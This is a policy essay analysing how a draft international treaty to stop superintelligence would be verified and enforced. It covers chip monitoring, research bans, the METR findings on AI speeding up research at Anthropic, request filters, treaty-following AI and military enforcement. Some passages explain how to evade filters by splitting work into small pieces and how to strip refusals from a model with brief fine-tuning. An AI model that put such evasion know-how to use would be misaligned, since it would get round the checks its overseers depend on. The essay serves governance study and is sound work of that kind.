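Governments will be least willing to allow physical access at military and intelligence data centres. Article VII lets the technical body use more automated checks and fewer foreign visits at sensitive sites. But automated checks are the least mature kind, and these are the sites where a rival would most suspect a secret project. A government could reduce the conflict by keeping AI chips out of its most secret buildings, or by accepting slow links and external power meters there, which reveal little about the work.

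If training were spread over many declared sites, inspectors would have to compare records and network traffic across sites and countries, so owners would have to share more information with the technical body. Older chips without modern security features would need external monitoring for as long as they remained in use.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, compare the checks in eight treaty and verification proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and only three include re-running declared work. They argue that monitoring known sites will remain workable even if dangerous training eventually needs far fewer chips, because inspectors watch each chip individually. If monitoring fails, someone can still cut the power to the building.

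This argument leaves out the main obstacles to cutting off a data centre's power, which are law, commerce and sovereignty. A large data centre may serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary customers, and its government would resist shutting it down over an uncertain measurement. The United States and China could also veto the technical body's shutdown orders, so the rule would be least dependable in the two countries with the most advanced AI projects.

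## Checking for self-improvement and forbidden research

A limit on large training runs does not stop AI from improving through better methods, which researchers can look for with small experiments. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared. In a week, those chips could run nearly 10,000 experiments of 10¹⁸ FLOP each, none of which would need approval. An existing AI model could design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results.

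Such a project might not get very far. Some methods may show their value only in large training runs, so a cap on those runs would slow research too. But Scher and colleagues point out that today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests much more efficient methods exist. So they want to restrict the research itself.

### Four kinds of restricted research

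Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI if those methods would be a large step towards superintelligence. It also restricts three kinds of research that could weaken the treaty's checks: ways to train models outside monitored sites or evade the thresholds, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. With more efficient chips, a secret data centre would use less electricity and be easier to hide.

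A division of the treaty's technical body classifies all restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Governments must prevent Banned research, and may allow Controlled research if they monitor it and let the division review it. The article gives no examples of either class, so scientists would not know which experiments were illegal until the division told them.

Members may not help with Banned research either, for instance by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. This rule is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that happened on its own territory.

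Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, stays legal. The division could extend the restrictions to approaches other than machine learning, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues worry about such approaches because they would probably need far fewer chips, which would make the register little use for finding them.

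### How many people officials would have to follow

Under Article IX, each government sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the limits to them and punishes violations. The agency also runs a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. The technical body would monitor where these people work, and the two countries would place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The earlier draft on If Anyone Builds It assigned the interviews and audits to an international agency. It also provided for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", a word that the November 2025 version drops.

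Scher and colleagues estimated how many people this would involve by adding up the listed contributors to six AI models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. The total was 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 because Anthropic, xAI and others publish no such lists. A much smaller group is probably essential. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

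The last column of the table assumes two interviews a year for each person, and 400 interviews a year for each team of officials.

| Group | Estimated size | Interview teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | 1–5 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 25 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 5,000 |
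| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Tens of thousands or more |

An inspectorate of 25 teams would be small, and even one of 350 would be possible. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring chip companies as organisations, because following a million employees individually would cost too much.

However, these figures cover the workforce of 2025, and a secret project that used AI agents as engineers might need only a few people, all unknown to officials. Officials could require laboratories to log what their agents do, but a secret project would not hand over its logs. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice large projects, but concede that a few researchers using ordinary hardware might go undetected.

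The interviews may also fail if a researcher's own government sends someone to watch, because few people would reveal their government's secret project in front of one of its officials. Sending an observer is still a sensible precaution, because a foreign official could use the meeting to recruit spies.

Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, far less than the $120 billion needed to replace four million H100s with more secure chips.

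### Protection for whistleblowers

Article X protects people who report hidden chips, forbidden research, false declarations or other violations in good faith. It covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as their relatives and close associates. Employers cannot use non-disclosure agreements to silence them, and governments may not prosecute or threaten them. Members must offer them and their families asylum and help them travel safely.

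Nuclear safeguards have no such rules, so only domestic law protects someone who reports a secret nuclear programme. There are precedents for asylum, however. A 1949 American law let the country admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments might see this as paying their citizens to defect.

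The draft partly undermines this protection. Another paragraph of Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the technical body would have to tell Beijing. It must also protect the engineer's identity, but if only thirty people knew about the project, the report's contents might reveal who wrote it. If China then punished the engineer, it would be up to the governing council to find a violation, and China could veto that finding. The treaty could reduce the danger by letting the technical body withhold a report from the government accused in it.

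### What the code figures show

An authority that watched researchers would not learn how much research AI is already doing. AI companies have begun to publish figures on this, but the figures are hard to interpret.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. The Chinese news article *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (Huxiu, 2026) gives the lab's figures for September. AI produced 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (bundles of changes that engineers add to the shared code) were fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

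A merge request counted as fully autonomous if it involved fewer than three rounds of human instructions. An engineer could make a change count as autonomous by putting five instructions into one message. The figure also gives a typo fix the same weight as a new training method, and leaves out work other than coding, such as choosing which experiments to run.

AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*), a formula known as Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would at most double the speed of research.

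For the same reason, the amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of its research speed. Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase total code output only up to a limit. In the example above, that limit is also a doubling. If a company's code output grows by much more than that, some of the code is probably for ideas that were not worth trying before.

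In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This may be consistent with the October figures, because AI can help a lot while people still direct most of the work. But a regulator who saw only the figures or only Kavukcuoglu's statement could easily get the wrong impression.

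### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast models improve. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

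Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main evidence, which comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

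The index would not measure progress on tasks without clear answers. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own measurements, in which the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically.

Inspectors who tested only released models would also have seen less of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at the public models could infer a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

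Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR secured the right to disclose that it had left things out. That disclosure may satisfy a reader who trusts METR, but a rival government would want to see the evidence.

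Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it would be to base a legal threshold on such a measure. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI has automated research, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If reasonable methods give results between 1.1 and 2.9, a company can nearly always find one that puts it below 2. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version of that report, the company thought the speed-up might already be more than twofold, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered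 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is also unreliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

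For a treaty, the most important uncertainty is whether AI can keep speeding up research when computing power does not grow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but that it could still slow progress later. Anthropic's experience is strong evidence that AI can speed up research at a frontier company, but weaker evidence about what a small secret project could achieve, because Anthropic had far more computing power than the MIRI draft would allow for training.

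### Reporting automation to governments

Companies choose which of these figures to publish. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed making such reports compulsory. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would require American developers to report every three months on how far they had automated AI research, if they had begun a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $100 million on training in a year. They would also have to report any major change within four business days. ARI modelled these rules on the reports that listed companies file with the US financial regulator.

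The main measure would be the share of computing power that AI uses for autonomous work in each of four categories of research. An auditor can check that share against the company's computing records. Developers have to estimate how many hours of human work their AI replaces, so ARI would accept those figures only as a supplement.

But a share can fall while the amount of automated research stays the same. Suppose AI agents use 10,000 of a company's 50,000 chips for autonomous research, which is 20%. If the company adds 50,000 chips for work that people direct, the share drops to 10%. The reports should also include the total amount of computing power. Neither figure would reveal an important discovery that needed few chips.

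Companies would also report what share of the AI's work people review, and whether the reviewers have the time, information and power to intervene. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a day and people review 5% of them. At 20 minutes each, the 500 reviews would take 21 people working eight hours a day. A single harmful change would still have a 95% chance of going unreviewed.

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill introduced by two members of Congress in August 2026, is much weaker. It concerns agreements under which the government tests frontier models before release. Each agreement would have to let the government ask how much of the research behind the model AI had done, including how much of that work no human reviewed. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research by itself.

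The office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, stresses that the bill creates no new mandates and keeps cooperation voluntary. A company could therefore avoid the questions by not signing an agreement. The bill would also miss models that a company never intends to release. This is a serious gap, because the office of the other sponsor, Rep. George Whitesides, gives as one reason for the bill that the most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees (press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Companies could also supply whatever metrics they already kept, so the government might be unable to compare them.

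Someone in government must be able to understand the reports. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, and better intelligence on AI development abroad. Other countries would learn little from either reporting scheme. ARI's filings would be confidential, so they could reassure China only if the US agreed to share them and China believed them.

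### Monitoring what finished models do

In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably could not speed up work on superintelligence very much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that checking inference, already harder than checking training, might become impossible if AI kept improving before a treaty took effect. METR's findings suggest that models have since become good enough at research for inference checks to matter.

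Power and network measurements can show that a chip is running a finished model, but not whether the model is helping a student with homework or designing a better training method. To find out, someone has to examine the requests and answers. Many AI companies already do this to catch people who want help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss.

Forbidden AI research would be harder to recognise, because it resembles ordinary programming. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and one in a million helps with forbidden research. A filter that catches 99% of those 1,000 requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others would raise 990 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Reviewing whole accounts over several weeks would work better, since a research project would produce many related requests. But careful researchers could spread their work over many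 accounts or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

The filter would also have to scan private conversations. A computer trusted by both sides could run the filter inside the data centre and report only the alarms, but investigators would still need to read some of the flagged text. If that text came from the developer's own research, it might contain the developer's most valuable secrets.

Nobody would filter models that people downloaded and ran on undeclared chips. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, a cluster of 16 could run 640 agents at 50 tokens a second each.

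Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a narrower rule in November 2026. According to Huxiu, he wants Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day ban on companies using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next generation. Inspectors could check part of this by confirming that the new model was not on the computers used for research. If the company released the model to customers during the ban, inspectors would again have to work out what people were using it for. The rule would also only delay the feedback loop, and the company could continue its research with the previous model.

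### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Legal scholars have proposed "treaty-following AI", meaning agents that refuse tasks that would breach a treaty. Such an agent would decline to design a forbidden training method or disguise a training run. Inspectors could test the model with forbidden tasks before approving it, so they would not need to read everyone's requests.

This could stop employees who break the rules without their company's knowledge, and it would make a secret project rely more on human engineers, who might reveal it. But it has some of the same problems as a filter. The agent would have to apply vague rules that experts disagree about, often without knowing the purpose of the task. It might refuse legitimate work and still help with a forbidden project that someone had divided into small steps.

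A government could also remove the refusals with further training. For a model with 20 billion parameters, training on ten million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly 20 minutes on one H100. That is less than 1/8,000 of the MIRI draft's approval threshold. Models that people downloaded before the treaty would not have such refusals at all. Treaty-following agents would therefore be most useful where the developer controls the weights and wants to comply, and least useful against a state that decides to cheat.

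### Scientific freedom and the "born secret" precedent

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend theirs as necessary. Their closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all information about building atomic weapons secret unless the government released it, even if a private citizen discovered it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

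The nuclear precedent shows that a democracy can restrict a whole field of knowledge for decades. However, much nuclear weapons research began in secret government programmes, whereas AI methods are already public. About 4.8 million people have taken one online course in machine learning. The United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996, but the techniques spread anyway. A ban on AI research could more plausibly slow new discoveries than suppress methods that are already widely known.

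Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists adopted guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would probably work well at universities but less well at companies, which pay for their own research and already keep much of it secret.

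The ban's vague boundaries are a bigger problem than the idea of a ban. Suppose a climate scientist finds a way to train weather models with a third of the usual data, and it also works for language models. The research began as a permitted application, but the result may be Banned. The draft lets researchers ask the division for a ruling and gives them a secure way to report accidental discoveries. It does not guarantee a quick answer or protect someone who guessed wrong, and the division can change the definitions later. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. Penalties that severe would make researchers avoid legal work near the boundary, unless the treaty gave them binding rulings within a fixed time.

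Critics can also object to surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. A scientist might face interviews by foreign officials and lifelong monitoring of their employment because of work that was legal at the time. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions would be narrow and the checks as non-invasive as possible. That argument is more convincing for a few hundred key researchers than for 70,000 conference participants. A fixed end date for monitoring each person and a right to appeal would make the monitoring less oppressive without weakening security much.

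The ban could also hinder research on making AI safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful. The division would have to decide whether to allow similar methods in future. Banning them would slow the safety research that Scher and colleagues want to succeed before anyone lifts the restrictions. Putting such work in the Controlled class would let it continue under supervision, but the supervisors would learn about every advance that could also make AI more powerful.

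## What happens when someone trains without approval

When inspectors discover an unapproved training run, the treaty's members have to stop it, if possible without starting a war. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows responses ranging from a refused permit to a military strike on the data centre.

### From complaint to penalty

The mildest responses don't require a finding of guilt. Inspectors can refuse to approve a run, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause. A government that discovers a run on its territory that exceeds the limits must stop and report it, and the run may resume only if the technical body agrees.

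Under Article XI, any member can send another member a complaint about a violation that its government has not reported, with copies to the governing council and the Director-General. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because software develops quickly, and they think even 5 days may be too long. In 5 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 43 times the draft's upper limit and about twice the computation used to train GPT-4.

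If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can go to the council, which may ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed sessions with experts or approve a challenge inspection. Meanwhile, the run could continue unless the technical body paused it. An automatic pause during every dispute would remove the advantage of stalling but would also let a rival stop any run just by making an accusation.

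Once the council finds a violation, it can penalise the state responsible. The most severe measures are "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage and military force.

| Response | Who decides | Can the United States or China block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a run | Inspectors from either country, or the technical body | Neither can force the other to approve |
| Pausing a run | Technical body | Yes |
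| Extra monitoring, loss of chips or a call for sanctions, as penalties | Council, by consensus | Yes |
| A state's own sanctions | That state | No |
| Protective Actions | Any member | No |

Bombing a data centre is the most drastic response, yet any member may decide to do it alone, while the council can take away a state's chips only if the United States and China both consent. The council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise a member that used force unnecessarily. However, such a ruling also needs consensus, so the United States or China could block one against itself.

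### The presumption about superintelligence

Article XII allows Protective Actions only against activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. An accused developer could claim to be building something else, such as a translation tool, and nobody could disprove that by inspecting a half-trained model. Article II removes this defence with a presumption that unauthorised development in breach of the training limits is aimed at superintelligence.

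The presumption makes sense for a secret run on 100,000 chips, since few people would take such a risk for a translation tool. It makes less sense near the lower threshold. Fifty H100s could reach 2 × 10²² FLOP in under five days, so a university department that forgot to apply for a permit would face the same presumption as a secret state project. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a comparable rule in 1986. The rule required anyone caught with illegal drugs to prove that they did not intend to sell them, and the court held that possessing a small amount does not show intent to sell.

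Article XII also requires Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate, which should protect the university from an air strike. But the draft does not say whether an accused developer may rebut the presumption with evidence. Allowing rebuttal for runs below the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would spare people who made honest mistakes, without giving the same excuse to developers far above the limit.

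The presumption is also limited to breaches of the training rules. If inspectors found 5,000 undeclared chips but no sign of training, the accusing state would need other evidence of what the owner planned to do with them.

### A company in a member state

Suppose a company secretly uses 1,000 H100s to train a model at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes about six days. This is the easiest case to handle if the government wants to comply. The government can send the police, cut off the power, seize the chips and prosecute the managers, using whatever fines and shutdown powers national law provides. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) expected most companies to obey the law and employees to report some of those that didn't.

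Seizing the chips does not remove the model, because somebody may already have copied the weights. Article XI's list of penalties does not mention deleting models. The list is not exhaustive, so the council could probably order deletion, but nobody could prove that the company had destroyed every copy. Catching a training run early is therefore much more valuable than punishing the company later.

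A government might also protect a company it considered important to its economy or army. Other members would then have to direct their complaint at the state.

### A state outside the treaty

Members would start by not selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that refuse to join, and by trying to stop smuggling. If a state still pursued superintelligence, members would normally try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. In an emergency they could skip these steps.

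Article XII then permits cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to annex territory, change a government or take resources, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It must stop once the treaty's authorities certify that the dangerous work has ended, or once the other state verifiably gives up its chips.

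Members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. This may reduce the risk of escalation between members, but a state outside the treaty has made no such promise. It and its allies might treat a strike on its data centre as an act of war.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for strict enforcement because a few governments might be reckless enough to proceed even if most understood the danger. Scher thinks governments should be less tempted to cheat than with nuclear weapons, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would hardly need the threat of an air strike to deter it, so enforcement has to work against governments that don't believe it and expect superintelligence to bring them wealth and power.

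### Leaving the treaty

Under Article XV, a state may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests", a phrase common in arms-control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

The MIRI draft adds a condition for withdrawal that Scher and colleagues did not readily find in earlier treaties. During the notice period, the departing state must transfer all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a site under council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it may still face Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence.

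This seems workable for a small country that rents most of its computing power, but it is hard to imagine the United States complying. If it left while the council had only two members, China would be the only member left, so the United States would have to destroy its AI industry or surrender it to an arrangement that China had approved. A government that felt threatened enough to leave would probably keep its chips.

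North Korea shows how little a notice period can achieve against a determined state. After inspectors asked to visit suspected plutonium sites, it announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions even though North Korea claimed to have left the treaty. By the end of 2017 it had carried out five more tests.

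Sanctions did heavy damage to North Korea's economy, but its leaders were willing to accept that. Sanctions might work better against a country whose AI industry depended on foreign chips and customers. They would also have to work faster. North Korea took more than three years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty to test a nuclear weapon, while a state that kept a large data centre could start a forbidden training run the day it withdrew from an AI treaty.

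### The strikes on Iran

Iran's nuclear programme has faced almost every response in the MIRI draft. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Security Council sanctions helped lead to a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In June 2025, Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States attacked several, including the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

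In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by up to two years. But they also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, which could then no longer verify the size or location of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. That loss of access matters for any treaty that relies on inspectors. The dispute continued, and the United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026. The resulting war spread to data centres, which Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) counts among the war's most vulnerable targets.

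So force delayed Iran's programme, but the attackers returned within eight months. A strike on a data centre might have a more lasting effect, since few countries can replace advanced AI chips on their own and the treaty would control new ones. But a model is easier to save than a centrifuge, because engineers can copy its weights to another country. If they had already done so, the attack would destroy the hardware and leave the dangerous model intact.

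The attackers could also be wrong about the threat. Article XII requires "credible evidence", but in 2003 the American and British governments presented what they considered credible evidence of chemical and biological weapons in Iraq. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles. A secret AI project would be at least as hard to identify from outside.

### Self-defence under the UN Charter

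The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on Article 51. They argue that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act before a superintelligence exists.

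International lawyers disagree about how early a state may defend itself. Some read Article 51 literally and require an attack to have begun. Many others accept force against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite an American diplomatic letter about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. According to the letter, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Very few lawyers accept preventive force against a danger that might develop later. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded that a state facing such a threat should take its case to the Security Council.

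Training an AI model does not fit well into any of these categories. It is not an armed attack, and the developer may not intend to harm anyone. Article XII requires that the forbidden AI work be imminent, rather than an attack. In a somewhat similar case in 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce material for nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing as a clear violation of the Charter.

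The best legal defence of Article XII relies on a broader view of imminence, which some American, British and Israeli officials have supported. On this view, a state may act if it faces its last opportunity to prevent a catastrophic attack. A superintelligence might leave no later opportunity. But this defence still requires an intended attack, and it would cover only projects close to success. It would not justify force against a training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, whatever Article II presumes about the developer's aim.

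The members could not make such attacks lawful by agreeing among themselves. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties, and states that never accepted the members' treaty would not be bound by it. Members could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but lawyers dispute whether that consent would still count if the government objected at the time of the strike.

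Sabotaging an unapproved training run could itself break international law. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, classified Stuxnet as a use of force. A cyberattack that only slowed a training run would probably not be a use of force, but it might still violate the target state's sovereignty.

The clearest lawful route is a Security Council resolution. It could work against a small state with no powerful allies. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so it would fail against any of them or any state that one of them chose to protect.

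### When the United States or China is accused

Suppose American intelligence finds a secret Chinese training run. Washington can complain under Article XI, and Beijing has five days to explain. If Beijing denies everything, it can use its council veto to block an inspection. It can also veto a finding of violation, which is required for any penalty. Washington could do the same if the roles were reversed.

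The United States accused Russia of violating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied this, and no institution could issue a binding ruling. The United States withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits. A treaty on AI could collapse in the same way, leaving both powers free to race.

That prospect is a deterrent, since the cheating state's rival would no longer hold back. The accuser could also impose sanctions or use Article XII without the council's consent. To restrain the two leading AI powers, then, the treaty relies on what each could do alone against the other. It helps by giving both better information through inspectors, registers and reports.

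Deterring a government from training without approval can require a very high chance of punishment. Let *G* be what the government expects to gain from cheating successfully, *L* what it would lose if caught and punished, and *d* the probability that its rival both detects the project and punishes it. Cheating looks worthwhile if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, which means *d* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of punishment is enough to deter. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance must be at least about 91%. A rival that detected nine projects in ten but was willing to punish only half of those would punish 45% of projects, too few to deter cheating in either case.

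Governments could improve these odds by making detection more likely, making the punishment harsher, or changing what each side expects to gain. If leaders agreed with Scher that a superintelligence would probably kill its makers, *G* would be negative and they would have no reason to cheat. Evidence about the dangers of AI may therefore improve compliance as much as inspections do.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to stop a change in the balance of power, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. If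 so, force would become likely only late, when the attacker had the least time to find the right target.

### Mutual sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists believe that the great powers would stop each other from building superintelligence even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI, or risked losing control of it, could expect its rivals to disable the project. They would start with spying and then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

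Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage between states is already the default situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to keep the balance stable by agreeing not to fortify data centres, placing them far from cities and making clear which actions would provoke an attack. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections, which could show that a data centre was only serving ordinary customers.

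The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weak in one important way. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, and they would know that one had happened. Under MAIM, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, the core of the threat is that a rival will disable the project before it succeeds, rather than retaliate afterwards. If the rival notices the project too late, deterrence has failed, and if it acts on a false alarm, it has attacked a harmless data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

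In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work if the United States were ahead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

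Each step is uncertain. China might not expect to lose its power, because even a superintelligence could struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. It might prefer to steal the American model or catch up quickly. It might also never find the right moment to attack, since the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually without crossing an obvious line. Delaney notes that an unclear line can still deter; NATO's members, for example, do not announce exactly when they would shoot down an intruding aircraft. China could also start with small acts of sabotage to show that it was serious.

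Wildeford is among those who doubt that threats of sabotage would deter states (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should adopt measures to make the situation more stable. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants no deterrence at all, but it does not show that deterrence would work.

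Better computer security could make matters worse, because if cyberattacks no longer worked against large AI projects, the only remaining threat would be missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls this situation dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but not a rival superpower. Most licensing proposals would require much stronger security to stop foreign spies from stealing the weights, so a government cannot fully satisfy both.

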